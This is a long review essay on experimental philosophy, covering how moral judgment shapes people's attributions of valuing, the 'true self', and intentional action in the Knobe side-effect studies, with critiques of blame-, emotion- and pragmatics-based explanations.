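Valuing something is different from wanting it. A frustrated parent may want to treat her child fairly but sometimes also want to scream at him. We would say she values fairness but not screaming. Philosophers usually explain the difference by what she approves of on reflection. Michael Smith holds that she values something only if she believes it is good, while David Lewis holds that she must want to want it. On either view, we can find out what she values without deciding whether it really is good.

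Knobe and Erica Roedder tested whether people use the word in this way. In one version of their story, a man called Jim lives in a culture where most people are extremely racist. Jim agrees with them and believes he ought to advance the interests of his own race at the expense of others. Yet he sometimes feels a pull in the opposite direction and does things that promote racial equality. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull. In another version, Jim lives in an egalitarian culture, believes in equality, and feels an unwelcome pull toward racial discrimination.

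In both versions, according to Smith and Lewis, Jim does not value what he feels pulled toward. But people tended to say that the first Jim valued racial equality and that the second did not value racial discrimination. Knobe and Roedder concluded that when people decide whether someone values a thing, one feature they look for is whether the thing is morally good. They also look for psychological features, such as whether the person believes the thing is good or feels guilty for failing to promote it, and no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

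Newman, De Freitas and Knobe repeated the experiment with 54 students in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014). The students answered on a scale from 1 to 9, where lower numbers meant stronger agreement. The average was 4.4 for the statement that Jim actually valued racial equality, despite his conscious beliefs, and 6.6 for the matching statement about discrimination. The students leaned only slightly toward saying that he valued equality, and more clearly against saying that he valued discrimination.

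Jim's two stories differ in the society he grows up in as well as in the goodness of what attracts him. Knobe and Roedder avoided this problem in another study by giving the same story to people with different moral views. *Lovers of the Good* (Kauppinen, 2006), a commentary on a draft of their paper, describes the study. In the story, Susan had a religious upbringing but became an atheist in college. She now believes that premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her future husband, but she still feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Knobe and Roedder gave the story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Mormons thought that refraining from premarital sex was good and said that Susan valued it, while the people in the park thought it was neutral and did not say that she valued it.

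Everyone read the same words about Susan, so their disagreement must come from differences between them. But their moral views may not be the direct cause. Members of a Bible study group may know more people who left a religion and later returned to it, which would give them factual reasons to take Susan's guilt seriously.

### The good true self

Psychologists have studied a related idea, the "true self", which is the person someone really is deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to say a person's behavior reflected her true self when they thought the behavior was morally good, and which behavior they thought good depended on their own values. Observers did not consistently identify the true self with either a person's considered beliefs or the feelings she couldn't suppress.

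In one of their studies, participants read about a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his beliefs. In one version, he felt a strong distaste for people who engaged in homosexual behavior but believed, on reflection, that it was perfectly acceptable. In the other, he had a strong desire to sleep with men but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. Participants were asked whether his belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say yes for the accepting belief but not for the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite. Participants' judgments about what the man was really like therefore tended to match their own values.

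Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the other studies with 803 Americans. The first tested whether people see a change for the better as reflecting the true self more than a change for the worse. The second tested whether the answer depends on the observer's politics. Both findings replicated, but the effect sizes changed a good deal. Lee and Feldman measured them with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when an effect accounts for more of the variation in people's answers. The effect of moral direction fell from .39 to .20 when people had to choose between the true self and the surface self. The effect of politics rose from .04 to .35, but these two figures are not strictly comparable because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale in that study and let people describe themselves as neither liberal nor conservative.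 Even so, the replication gives much stronger evidence than the original did that observers with different values see different true selves.

These beliefs may explain the results about Jim. In the experiment with 54 students, Newman and colleagues also asked whether Jim's true self drew him toward equality (or discrimination). Students agreed more about equality (average 4.1) than about discrimination (5.6), where lower again means more agreement. Their ratings of how far Jim's feelings and beliefs drew him that way hardly differed between the two versions. In a statistical analysis, only the true-self ratings accounted for part of the difference in what students said he valued.

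That analysis is weak evidence about cause and effect. "What Jim actually values, despite his conscious beliefs" means nearly the same as "what Jim's true self draws him toward", so answers to the two questions would probably correlate whichever judgment people made first. Newman and colleagues therefore ran a final experiment that directly manipulated beliefs about the true self. They conclude from the whole series that these beliefs influence what people say an agent values.

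They found the same pattern in judgments about happiness and weakness of will. In the happiness experiment, 161 adults read about people who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Some of these people lived morally good lives, such as a nurse who helped patients, and others lived morally bad ones, such as a nurse who poisoned them. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the person was happy averaged 6.3 for the good lives and 5.2 for the bad ones. Participants were also more likely to say that the people who lived bad lives felt differently deep down, although the stories gave no sign of it.

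In a study of weakness of will, 139 adults read about a professional criminal who does the opposite of what he had decided was best. In one story, an assassin decides to quit but then kills someone for money. In another, he decides to go on killing but then gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for other work. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that the man showed weakness of will averaged 5.7 when he did wrong and 2.7 when he did right. These averages also include ratings of a robber in a nearly identical pair of stories. If people think the second assassin's true self never wanted to kill, they can see his change of mind as strength.

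### Is goodness part of what "valuing" means?

Kauppinen accepts that people are more likely to say that someone values a thing if they themselves think it is good, but he denies that this makes goodness part of the concept of valuing. An observer's opinions can influence what she believes about another person's mind without being part of what she says about it. Suppose a teacher who loves a novel hears a bright student say contradictory things about it, and concludes that the student really liked it. Her own opinion helped her reach this conclusion, but "the student liked it" still describes only the student, and it is false if the student was bored.

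Kauppinen thinks that people interpret others by Davidson's principle of charity. To make sense of someone, we assume as far as the evidence allows that her attitudes are consistent, that most of her beliefs are true and that she cares about what is good. We also fill in details that nobody has told us. In the draft that Kauppinen discusses, the man torn between racism and equality is called George, and he also feels guilty. When George has racist beliefs and egalitarian feelings, we can easily imagine how he came to have both. Perhaps he has met people of other races, felt natural sympathy for them and begun to doubt what his culture taught him, like Huckleberry Finn, who can't bring himself to turn in an escaped slave. When George has egalitarian beliefs and feels guilty for helping people of other races, it is hard to imagine a sensible history that would explain the guilt. We therefore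 treat it as a glitch and conclude that he values equality.

Even a charitable observer attributes terrible values to someone when all the evidence shows that he has them, as it does for Hitler. The observer's own values affect the attribution only when the evidence is mixed, as it is in the stories Knobe and Roedder wrote.

Kauppinen also argues that charitable assumptions about other people are usually correct. For example, nearly everyone knows that it is wrong to kick a man who is lying on the ground, so a stranger probably does too. In the formula for inverse planning, this amounts to giving good goals a high P(goal) because they are common, without needing a term for whether a goal is good.

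This explains much of the evidence, but not all of it equally well. Kauppinen's account of George relies heavily on guilt, but the story about Jim doesn't mention guilt and still produces the asymmetry. Observers also can't be relying only on how common a value is in the person's surroundings. Most people in the first Jim's culture are extremely racist, so by that standard we should expect him to value discrimination. Kauppinen would reply that almost anyone who has ordinary dealings with people of other races comes to recognize their moral standing, unless he actively represses the knowledge. That may be true, but it is a claim about human nature that isn't part of the story.

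To test his explanation, Kauppinen proposed asking people about details the story leaves out, such as whether George has doubts about his moral beliefs, or feels bad when he sees someone of any race in pain. If people who say George values equality also tend to supply these details, they probably reached their answer by building a picture of his mind. Kauppinen thought structured interviews would work even better than a survey with fixed questions, since people may fill in the story in very different ways.

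The philosopher Chad Gonnerman also rejected Knobe and Roedder's conclusion that moral goodness is a feature of the concept of valuing. He argued that his results on the desires and moral beliefs people attribute to others undermine it, and suggested that biases in how we read other people's minds may explain the effect. If he is right, morality influences people's judgments before they consider whether the word "values" applies. The ratings of Jim's beliefs and feelings hardly differed between versions, which counts somewhat against this, but 54 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

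The outcome of this argument may not matter much to anyone who wants a neutral description of what people value. If Kauppinen is right that "Susan values chastity" is purely a statement about Susan's mind, then at least one group was wrong about her, because the Mormons and the people in the park disagreed about whether it was true. Charity may make observers more accurate when they agree with the person they are judging about what is good, but when they disagree, it can lead them to attribute values that the person doesn't have.

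### Two opposite tilts

People are more willing to say that the chairman was in favor of a bad outcome than a good one, but more willing to say that Jim values something good than something bad. The result for Jim doesn't contradict Pettit and Knobe's results for deciding, advocating and being in favor, even though valuing is also a positive attitude. Their claim was about side effects, and the outcome that attracts Jim is not a side effect.

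Jim's case also leaves more room for interpretation than the chairman's. The chairman says plainly that he doesn't care, whereas Jim has two conflicting attitudes, and readers have to choose which one represents him. The questions differ too, since "decided" and "in favor of" concern a single occasion, while "values" concerns something deeper and more lasting. Someone could consistently think that the chairman was in favor of the harm that day but that, deep down, he cares about nature like everyone else.

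Because the direction of the effect changes, we have no simple way to correct for moral judgment in what people say about others. Discounting every report of a bad attitude might bring us closer to the truth about the chairman. But people already hesitate to say that anyone values something bad, so discounting the few such reports they make would take us further from the truth about people like Jim.

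## Does the wish to blame, or emotion, produce the effect?

If moral judgment affected people's answers in only one way, such as through anger at the agent, we could correct for it more easily by giving more weight to calm observers. The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer have proposed explanations of this kind, in which the ordinary concept of intentional action is morally neutral but people misapply it because they want to blame someone.

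### Blaming first

We might expect an observer to work out what the agent knew and wanted, decide whether he acted intentionally, and only then decide how much to blame him. Alicke and Nadelhoffer think that people often go in the opposite direction. In the chairman's case, the steps would be:

1. The reader learns that the chairman is willing to harm the environment and condemns him at once.
2. Having condemned him, the reader wants to blame him.
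3. The reader goes back over the evidence, looking for anything that would justify the blame and discounting whatever would excuse him.
4. The reader concludes that he harmed the environment intentionally, and treats this as a reason for the blame.

In the help case there is no harm to blame him for, so the reader applies the neutral concept and says "no".

Knobe, who rejects this explanation, compares it to the work of a district attorney's office, where lawyers examine the evidence to get a conviction. He also gives an example of how a judgment can be biased even when the concept itself is neutral. If John sleeps with Bill's girlfriend, Bill may decide that John's poetry was never any good, but it doesn't follow that sexual behavior is one of Bill's standards for judging poetry.

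As Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017) explain in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, Alicke does not think the first reaction has to be an emotion, though emotion can strengthen it. There are therefore two claims to test. If emotion produces the effect, people who feel less of it should show a smaller asymmetry. If the wish to blame produces it, with or without emotion, making people blame the agent more should make them more willing to say he acted intentionally.

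### People with blunted emotions

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2006) tested the first claim in *Does emotion mediate the relationship between an action's moral status and its intentional status?* They gave both chairman stories to seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or its connections. This region, behind the forehead, helps regulate emotion. The patients had normal intelligence but abnormal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, such as images of mutilation. For comparison, 936 people without brain damage read the same stories on a website.

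| | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Called the harm intentional | 7 of 7 | 80.2% |
| Called the help intentional | 2 of 7 | 9.4% |
| Called only the harm intentional | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 72.1% |

If emotion pushed people toward calling the harm intentional, some of these patients should have denied that it was, but none did. Two of them lacked the usual asymmetry because they also called the help intentional.

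The results from these seven patients make it unlikely that the effect disappears without normal emotion, but the sample is too small to reveal a modest change. If only 70% of such patients would call the harm intentional, all seven in a sample would still do so about 8% of the time. Young and colleagues also acknowledge that six of the seven were male and that other parts of the brain process emotion too. They reject only the strong hypothesis that emotional responses entirely explain the asymmetry.

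Adolescents with psychopathic traits, another group with blunted emotions, also show the asymmetry. But according to Díaz and colleagues, both groups tend to have exaggerated anger responses, and anger is the emotion that earlier research had most consistently linked to blame.

### Making people angry

Díaz and colleagues ran three experiments on anger. In the first, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about how easily they get angry and then read one version of the chairman story. People more prone to anger rated the harm as slightly less intentional (a correlation of −.27), which is the opposite of what the anger explanation predicts.

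In the second experiment, half of the 238 participants wrote about something that had made them extremely angry, and the others wrote about grocery shopping. Everyone then judged both versions of the chairman story. The asymmetry was nearly the same in the two groups. However, the median rating for harm was at the top of the scale in both, so anger could hardly have raised it.

The third experiment used stories that draw less extreme answers. One is about a city planner who fights pollution, knowing that his plan will increase joblessness, and the other is a version of Knobe's story about the lieutenant. Beforehand, each of the 215 participants wrote about something that had made them angry, something that had amused them, or shopping. This time the median rating was 6 out of 8, so ratings could have risen or fallen, but they did not differ reliably among the three groups.

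These results count against the idea that being in an angry mood makes side effects seem more intentional. They are weaker evidence about anger at the chairman himself, because the writing task made people angry about something else, and only mildly. In the second experiment, the median anger rating at the end of the survey was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 0 in the shopping group.

The experiments also don't show whether blame affects judgments of intention, because the writing tasks did not reliably change how much people blamed the agents. In all three experiments, people who gave more blame also rated the harm as more intentional, with correlations between .57 and .68. Díaz and colleagues conclude that a wish to blame might still explain part of the effect, if that wish doesn't depend on anger.

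### Evidence that emotion matters

In *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) argue that emotion contributes to the effect, but only when the side effect is bad. They wrote a large set of paired stories, which researchers have since also given to language models.

One of their experiments tested whether emotion could explain the whole asymmetry. Besides the two chairman stories, 386 people read a story in which the chairman knows his plan will turn the company's product yellow and doesn't care. People reacted much less strongly to the color change than to the help for the environment, yet they rated the color change as more intentional. So strength of emotion can't explain the ratings across all three stories. Within the harm story, though, people who reacted more strongly also tended to rate the harm as more intentional.

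The comparison with the yellow product also suggests that something lowers the ratings for help, in addition to whatever raises them for harm. But companies normally choose the color of their products, which may make a change of color seem intentional whatever the chairman says.

In another experiment, participants in a brain scanner judged 80 stories. Afterward they reread the stories and rated their emotional reaction, how much blame or credit the agent deserved, and how common the agent's behavior is. The analysis included 16 people. For bad side effects, more negative reactions went with higher ratings of intentionality, while beliefs about how common the behavior was made no detectable difference. For good side effects, emotional reactions made no detectable difference, but people gave lower ratings of intentionality when they thought the behavior was rarer.

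Participants with more activity in the amygdala, a region closely associated with emotion, also reported more negative reactions to the bad side effects and rated them as more intentional. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the emotional signal that matters comes from the amygdala. This is their reply to the study of brain-damaged patients, whose amygdalas were intact.

They suggest a different process for good side effects. People dislike the chairman who doesn't care about helping, so they withhold credit from him and deny that he helped intentionally. In a separate survey, 76% of those who read the help case viewed him negatively.

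Díaz and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the role of emotion in these results. Ngo and colleagues measured people's emotional reactions but did not change them, so the reactions may not have caused the judgments. When asked how the harm made them feel, people may have reported a cool evaluation ("that's bad") instead of an emotion. The amygdala also responds to things other than emotion, such as unfamiliar material. Finally, participants rated their reactions after judging intentionality, so some may have felt worse about a harm because they had already judged it intentional.

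### Which judgment comes first?

Whether blame comes before judgments of intentionality also matters for the doctrine of double effect, which is central to Catholic moral teaching. The doctrine holds that causing a harm intentionally can be wrong even where causing the same harm unintentionally would be permissible. Ngo and colleagues argue that this becomes circular if people must morally evaluate the harm before they can say whether it was intentional. The circularity is less of a problem if the doctrine depends on what the agent intended rather than on what the agent did intentionally, since most people deny that it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment.

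Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, defend the traditional order with a "step model" of blame. An observer notices that something bad has happened, then asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether he did it intentionally. Blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether he should and could have prevented the outcome. On this model, an observer can feel bad about the event from the start, but that isn't yet blame, because she doesn't know whether anyone is at fault.

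The step model also raises a possible problem for Alicke and Nadelhoffer. The chairman knew about the harm and could have stopped it, so a reader who wants to blame him can do so without calling the harm intentional. Some people in the German survey did this. But they blamed him less than the others did, so a reader who wanted to blame him as much as possible would still have a motive to call the harm intentional.

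Knobe describes two tests by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle of whether judgments of intentionality come before blame or after it. First, they asked people about the chairman story and compared statistical models of how the answers were related. A model in which judgments of intentionality influence blame fitted the answers better than one in which blame influences judgments of intentionality. Second, they measured how long people took to make each judgment. People generally judged intentionality before blame, though the difference was statistically significant for only some of the side-effect stories.

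Ngo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by a similar statistical method. They compared a model in which emotion affects blame, and blame affects intentionality, with one in which emotion affects intentionality first. The path through blame was stronger, but this comparison can't establish the causal order. If all three ratings are on a common scale and correlate positively, the path through blame will usually be stronger whenever emotional reactions correlate more with blame than with intentionality. That might happen because people rated their emotions and blame in the same session, after leaving the scanner.

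The response times are better evidence, because they don't depend on choosing between models of the same correlations. But they show only when people are ready to answer a question, and a reader might feel an immediate urge to condemn the chairman but take longer to decide how much blame he deserves.

Guglielmo and Malle (2010) went further in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, concluding that blameworthiness does not affect whether people see an action as intentional. In four of their six studies, judgments of intentionality varied with how much the agent desired the outcome, for both moral and non-moral actions. This is good evidence that desire affects these judgments, but it doesn't rule out that blame does too, since an agent who wants to do harm is also easier to blame.

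### Changing the agent's character

A more direct test is to change how much people blame the agent and see whether their judgments of intentionality change too. In an unpublished experiment that Knobe reports, Keys and Pizarro gave people the chairman stories along with information that made the chairman seem either nice or nasty. The information changed how much people blamed him but had no significant overall effect on whether they thought he acted intentionally. Whether he harmed or helped the environment still affected their judgments of intentionality.

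However, the overall result combines opposite patterns for men and women. Women tended to rate the act as more intentional when the chairman was nasty, while men tended to do so when he was nice. A wish to blame could explain the women's answers but not the men's. Knobe says he has no idea why the difference arose, and it may be due to chance, since nobody seems to have predicted it.

In a later experiment, character did affect judgments of intentionality. Seventy-eight psychology students at two English universities each judged 24 stories about agents with good or bad characters. They rated harm as more intentional if the agent's character was bad, and help as more intentional if it was good. But the difference in how much they blamed good and bad agents for harm was too small to count as reliable by the researchers' standard, so it is hard to attribute the difference in intentionality to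 blame. Students also rated harm as more intentional than help for both kinds of agent.

Character can influence these judgments without any wish to blame, because it is evidence about what someone wants. A kind person who says she can't be concerned with a good side effect may still be glad of it. In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) makes a similar point about one of Alicke's experiments. People thought a driver was more responsible for causing an accident if he was trying to hide cocaine than if he was trying to hide a gift. Alicke sees this as a sign that people wanted to blame the drug user. Guglielmo replies that people may reasonably have inferred he was more reckless. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to make the agent more blameworthy without giving any new evidence about what he knew or wanted.

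Some researchers still think that blame matters. The psychologist Cory Clark holds that wishing to blame or praise someone makes an action seem more intentional. *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance* gives this view some support, using cases where an outcome comes about in a strange way, such as a wild shot that happens to hit its target. As the route to the outcome became stranger, people gave less blame or credit, and the asymmetry in their judgments of intentionality shrank in proportion. But people also became less inclined to say that the agent had performed the action at all, which could itself lower both kinds of judgment.

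### Blame for the outcome and badness of the act

Someone can think that an act is bad without blaming the agent for what follows from it. Knobe uses this distinction to explain how moral judgment could come before judgments of intentionality even if blame comes after them. A reader can see that harming the environment is bad before deciding whether the chairman is to blame. The evidence on character and response times counts against the view that blame influences judgments of intentionality, but not against the view that badness does.

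The clearest attempt to separate the two used judgments about what caused an outcome. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Most people say the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

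A wish to blame the professor for the missing pens doesn't seem to explain this answer. Hitchcock and Knobe used stories in which someone does something wrong but the outcome is good, so there is no bad outcome to blame anyone for. As an illustration, Knobe imagines that the receptionist was planning to stab the department chair in the eye with a pen, and the lack of pens saves the chair. In the experiments, people still thought that the person who had done something wrong was more of a cause than the one who had not, even though calling someone the cause of a good outcome would be an odd way to justify blaming him.

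This is strong evidence that a bad act can influence judgments of causation without blame for the outcome. It is weaker evidence about intentional action, because people may judge causes and intentions by different processes.

Badness could also influence judgments of intentionality without a wish to blame. In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds* suggests that people require less evidence of intention when an outcome is bad, because overlooking a deliberate harm is more dangerous than overlooking a deliberate kindness. For example, a knife thrower's assistant who gets a small cut has good reason to take the possibility of malice seriously before the next show.

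Guglielmo objects that Knobe has not specified what the first moral judgment responds to. The judgment can't respond only to how bad the outcome is, because people seldom call a harmful side effect intentional if the agent didn't know it would happen, and they are less likely to do so if he felt terrible about it. If a judgment of badness comes first, it must already take some account of what the agent knew and how he felt.

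## Is the effect an artefact of how the question is asked?

Explanations based on blame or emotion assume that people who call the chairman's harm intentional believe what they say, but perhaps they don't. If a stranger with a survey asks whether a man who knowingly harmed the environment did so intentionally, answering "no" can sound like defending him. People may answer "yes" only to avoid giving that impression.

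### The pragmatic account

Philosophers call this the pragmatic account because it concerns what people convey by using a word, not what the word literally means. Steadman and Adams (2019) argue for it in *Conceitos populares, pesquisas e ação intencional*, a Portuguese translation of a chapter they published in English in 2007. They want to defend the Simple View, which holds that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it, so they have to explain why most people seem to disagree.

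In their view, ordinary speakers have only a hazy idea of what makes an action intentional. Even philosophers disagree about whether a basketball player can intend to make a long shot that she will probably miss. But everyone knows how to scold someone with "You did that on purpose!" and how to make an excuse with "I didn't do it on purpose." Readers of the harm case disapprove of the chairman's indifference, and saying that he acted intentionally is the strongest way to condemn it. They probably don't consider whether he intended the harm. In the help case, "he helped intentionally" would sound like praise, which readers don't want to give to a man who doesn't care, so they say "no".

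Alicke and Nadelhoffer think the wish to blame the chairman distorts what people believe about him, while on the pragmatic account it changes only what they say about him.

### Attempts to cancel the effect

Philosophers of language have a standard test for whether a sentence means something or merely suggests it. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "in fact, they all have" without contradicting herself. The suggestion is therefore not part of what the sentence means. But a speaker who says "She is a widow" does contradict herself if she adds "but she has never been married".

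"He didn't harm the environment intentionally" suggests that the chairman is not to blame, but adding "but he is still to blame" cancels that suggestion. If the pragmatic account is right, most people who have the chance to add this should say what they really think, which is that the harm was not intentional.

In an early test suggested by Mele and the philosopher Hugh McCann, Knobe explained to participants that a person can deserve blame for something he did unintentionally, but this made no significant difference to their answers about harm. In 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski worded the answers so that participants could deny that the chairman acted intentionally and still hold him responsible, but the effect remained.

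Steadman and Adams ran their own test with 49 students at the University of Delaware. Some read the harm case and chose whether the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, or both knowingly and intentionally. The others read a morally neutral story, in which the chairman knows the new program will alert the company's competitors and doesn't care, and chose between matching answers.

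| | Harmed the environment | Alerted competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly and intentionally | 80% | 29% |
| Knowingly but not intentionally | 20% | 71% |

Most students separated knowing from acting intentionally in the neutral story, where there was nobody to condemn, so they were able to make the distinction. But only a fifth made it in the harm case. Steadman and Adams conclude that the habit of using "intentionally" to condemn people is very hard to break, even for someone who knows that blame doesn't require it. They compare these students with philosophy students who criticize an argument for the existence of God and then, in the same exercise, say that God must have made the world because it had to come from somewhere.

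This reply makes the pragmatic account hard to test. The account would have been supported if most students had chosen "knowingly but not intentionally" in the harm case, yet Steadman and Adams also count the opposite result as a sign that the habit is strong. And if nearly everyone uses a word in a certain way, even when offered an alternative, it is hard to say how this habit differs from a rule about what the word means.

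McCann, who also holds the Simple View, tried to make people notice the tension in their answers. He asked some people either whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally or whether it was his intention to harm it, and asked others both questions. He expected people who saw both to answer them the same way. Among those who saw only one question, 63% said "yes" to "intentionally" and 27% to "intention". Among those who saw both, the figures were 80% and 12%, so the gap widened from 36 percentage points to 68. In a second experiment, which asked whether the chairman "intended" the harm, it widened from 22 points to 44.

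People who denied that harm was the chairman's intention but then said he acted intentionally may have taken the two questions to be about different things, and seeing the questions together may have made the difference clearer. A defender of the pragmatic account could say instead that people felt their first answer let him off lightly and made up for it with the second, but that explanation is more complicated.

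### Avoiding the word "intentionally"

If the trouble comes from the word "intentionally", we can look for evidence that doesn't use it. This was the original purpose of Knobe's experiment with the phrase "in order to". Suppose a man gets up to fetch a beer and trips on the way to the refrigerator. It would be wrong to say that he tripped in order to get a beer, or in order to do anything else, because he didn't trip intentionally. Most philosophers accept that only intentional actions can be explained this way. So if people accept that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits, they presumably regard the harm as intentional.

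People accepted the sentence about harm more readily than the matching sentence about help. Knobe points out that saying a sentence sounds wrong does not excuse the chairman, so people had no reason to hide their real opinion. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to come from people trying not to excuse him, though some may have accepted the sentence about harm only because making the profit meant causing the harm.

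Another way around the problem is to test people who are less sensitive to what a remark suggests. Tiziana Zalla and colleagues gave side-effect stories to people with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis that is now part of the autism spectrum. People with this diagnosis often have difficulty with indirect language such as hints and irony, so the pragmatic account predicts that they will show a weaker effect. They still showed the asymmetry, at least in some stories. How much this counts against the account depends on whether these participants missed the suggestion that "not on purpose" is an excuse. They may have learned this from being scolded, even if they miss irony.

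### Choosing the best description

In the last two experiments of *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle replaced the usual yes-or-no question with a choice among several descriptions of what the agent did, including that he brought about the side effect "knowingly" and that he did so "intentionally". People rarely chose "intentionally", even when the side effect was bad. Guglielmo and Malle took this as evidence that the yes-or-no question leads people to call side effects intentional when they don't really see them that way.

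Steadman and Adams had also offered "knowingly", and 80% of their students still called the harm intentional. The results probably differ because Guglielmo and Malle made people choose between "knowingly" and "intentionally". Both of Steadman and Adams's answers included "knowingly", so their students only had to decide whether to add "intentionally". Someone asked for the best description of a plant may choose "oak" over "tree" without denying that it is a tree. Similarly, someone may think that the chairman harmed the environment both knowingly and intentionally, but choose "knowingly" because the story leaves no doubt that he knew.

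Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016) replied to Guglielmo and Malle with three studies. In the first, they found that the standard questions do not exaggerate how intentional people think the harm is, which directly answers the objection about wording. In the other two, people's moral evaluations still accounted for part of the asymmetry after the researchers controlled for various non-moral factors, such as what the agent wanted. This result is a statistical association, so the evaluations may not have caused the judgments of intentionality.

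### One long statement

Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, argue that earlier attempts to cancel the effect failed because they didn't let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They wrote a statement that he didn't harm the environment intentionally, but that he harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. One group read the harm case and rated how far they agreed with this statement. Two other groups rated only a denial that he acted intentionally, one group for the harm case and one for the help case.

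People who saw only the denial showed the usual asymmetry, but people who saw the long statement about harm agreed with it about as much as others agreed that the chairman didn't help intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the effect.

The problem is that people had to give one rating to several claims. A reader who thinks the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserves blame would disagree with the first part of the statement and strongly agree with the rest. Rejecting the whole statement would seem to excuse him, so she may agree with it despite the first part. Lindauer and Southwood wanted to remove the pressure to condemn the chairman, but in that case the same pressure would favour the answer that supports their view.

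Justin Sytsma, Robert Bishop and John Schwenkler ran three experiments to find out what people thought of the separate parts. In the first, 67 people read the harm case and ranked four statements, which covered every combination of "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with "responsible" or "not responsible". The two statements that called the chairman responsible condemned him as strongly as Lindauer and Southwood's did, and differed only on whether he acted intentionally. Of the four statements, 52.2% of people ranked "intentionally" and "responsible" first, and 20.9% ranked "not intentionally" and "responsible" first. Between these two, 65.7% preferred "intentionally".

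The remaining 27% gave the top rank to a statement that the chairman was not responsible at all. Hardly anyone who reads the harm case thinks this, so some people may have misread the long statements or ranked them in the wrong order. Their answers make the percentages less exact but are unlikely to have created the preference for "intentionally".

In the second experiment, 250 people rated the statements instead of ranking them. Fifty people saw all four, and each of the others saw one. If people call the harm intentional only because they have no other way to condemn the chairman, they should agree less with "intentionally harmed and is responsible" when they also see a statement that condemns him without calling the harm intentional. But ratings hardly differed between people who saw that statement alone and people who saw all four, 80% of whom agreed that he "intentionally harmed and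 is responsible".

However, half of those 50 people also agreed that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally but was responsible. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, since only 10% agreed both with the statement that he harmed it intentionally and was responsible and with the statement that he did not harm it intentionally and was not responsible. So people do agree with Lindauer and Southwood's statement, but we can't infer that they reject the opposite one.

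In the third and simplest experiment, 54 people first rated the statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment, was morally responsible and should be blamed. So they had already condemned him when they rated a second statement, that he harmed the environment intentionally. On average they clearly agreed with it, and nobody accepted the first statement but rejected the second.

That last result is surprising, because about a fifth of participants in two other experiments did separate the two ideas (20% of Steadman and Adams's students in one, and the 20.9% who ranked "not intentionally but responsible" first in the other). If the true rate were 20%, the chance that none of 54 people would separate them would be less than one in 100,000. The samples came from different places, but the form of the question probably also matters. People seem more likely to distinguish acting knowingly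 from acting intentionally when the answer options state the difference explicitly.

### Two meanings, or two questions?

Some people agree both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't. One suggestion from Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler is that these people read the denial as "not merely". We can say "Jane didn't make dinner, but prepared a sumptuous feast" without meaning that there was no dinner. But this reading is less natural when the second half of the sentence has its own subject, as in "but she prepared a feast", and the statement about the chairman has that form.

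A more promising suggestion is that "intentionally" has a wide meaning and a narrow one. An agent acts intentionally in the wide sense if he knew what he was doing and is responsible for it, but the narrow sense also requires that he wanted the outcome or used it as a means. People may read "not intentionally, but knowingly" in the narrow sense because "but" contrasts the two words. It can then be true both that he acted "intentionally" and that he acted "not intentionally, but knowingly". It would still be odd for people to switch between meanings on a single page, though no experiment seems to rule it out.

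Nichols and Ulatowski had found signs that "intentionally" has two meanings when they asked participants to explain their answers. People who said that the chairman acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, and people who denied it tended to mention his motive. Nichols and Ulatowski proposed that some people always go by knowledge, some always go by motive, and the rest use either one depending on the case. According to *Experimental philosophy and individual differences*, only about a third of their participants gave the asymmetric pair of answers, calling the harm intentional but not the help. Another third called both intentional, and the last third called neither intentional. But most of the American students who read about a high chief gave the asymmetric pair, and the German survey suggests that most Germans would too.

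If most people do answer asymmetrically, stable differences in how individuals use the word can't be the main explanation. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe makes a related argument about philosophical thought experiments in general: when a case produces strong intuitions on both sides, this is mostly because individual people feel pulled both ways. That would explain why 25 people accepted both statements about the chairman.

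An ambiguous word produces an asymmetry only if people use one meaning for harm and the other for help. In studying how this might happen, Laurent, Clark and Schweitzer (2015) argue that people normally apply the idea of intentional action to what someone does, not to unintended outcomes. The chairman intentionally started a program, but harming the environment was not a separate thing he did. Whether he "intentionally harmed the environment" is therefore a strange question, and people have to decide what it means.

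There are at least two reasonable ways to take it:

| What the reader takes the question to be | Answer for harm | Answer for help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he choose to start the program, knowing what it would do to the environment? | Yes | Yes |
| Was he trying to affect the environment in this way? | No | No |

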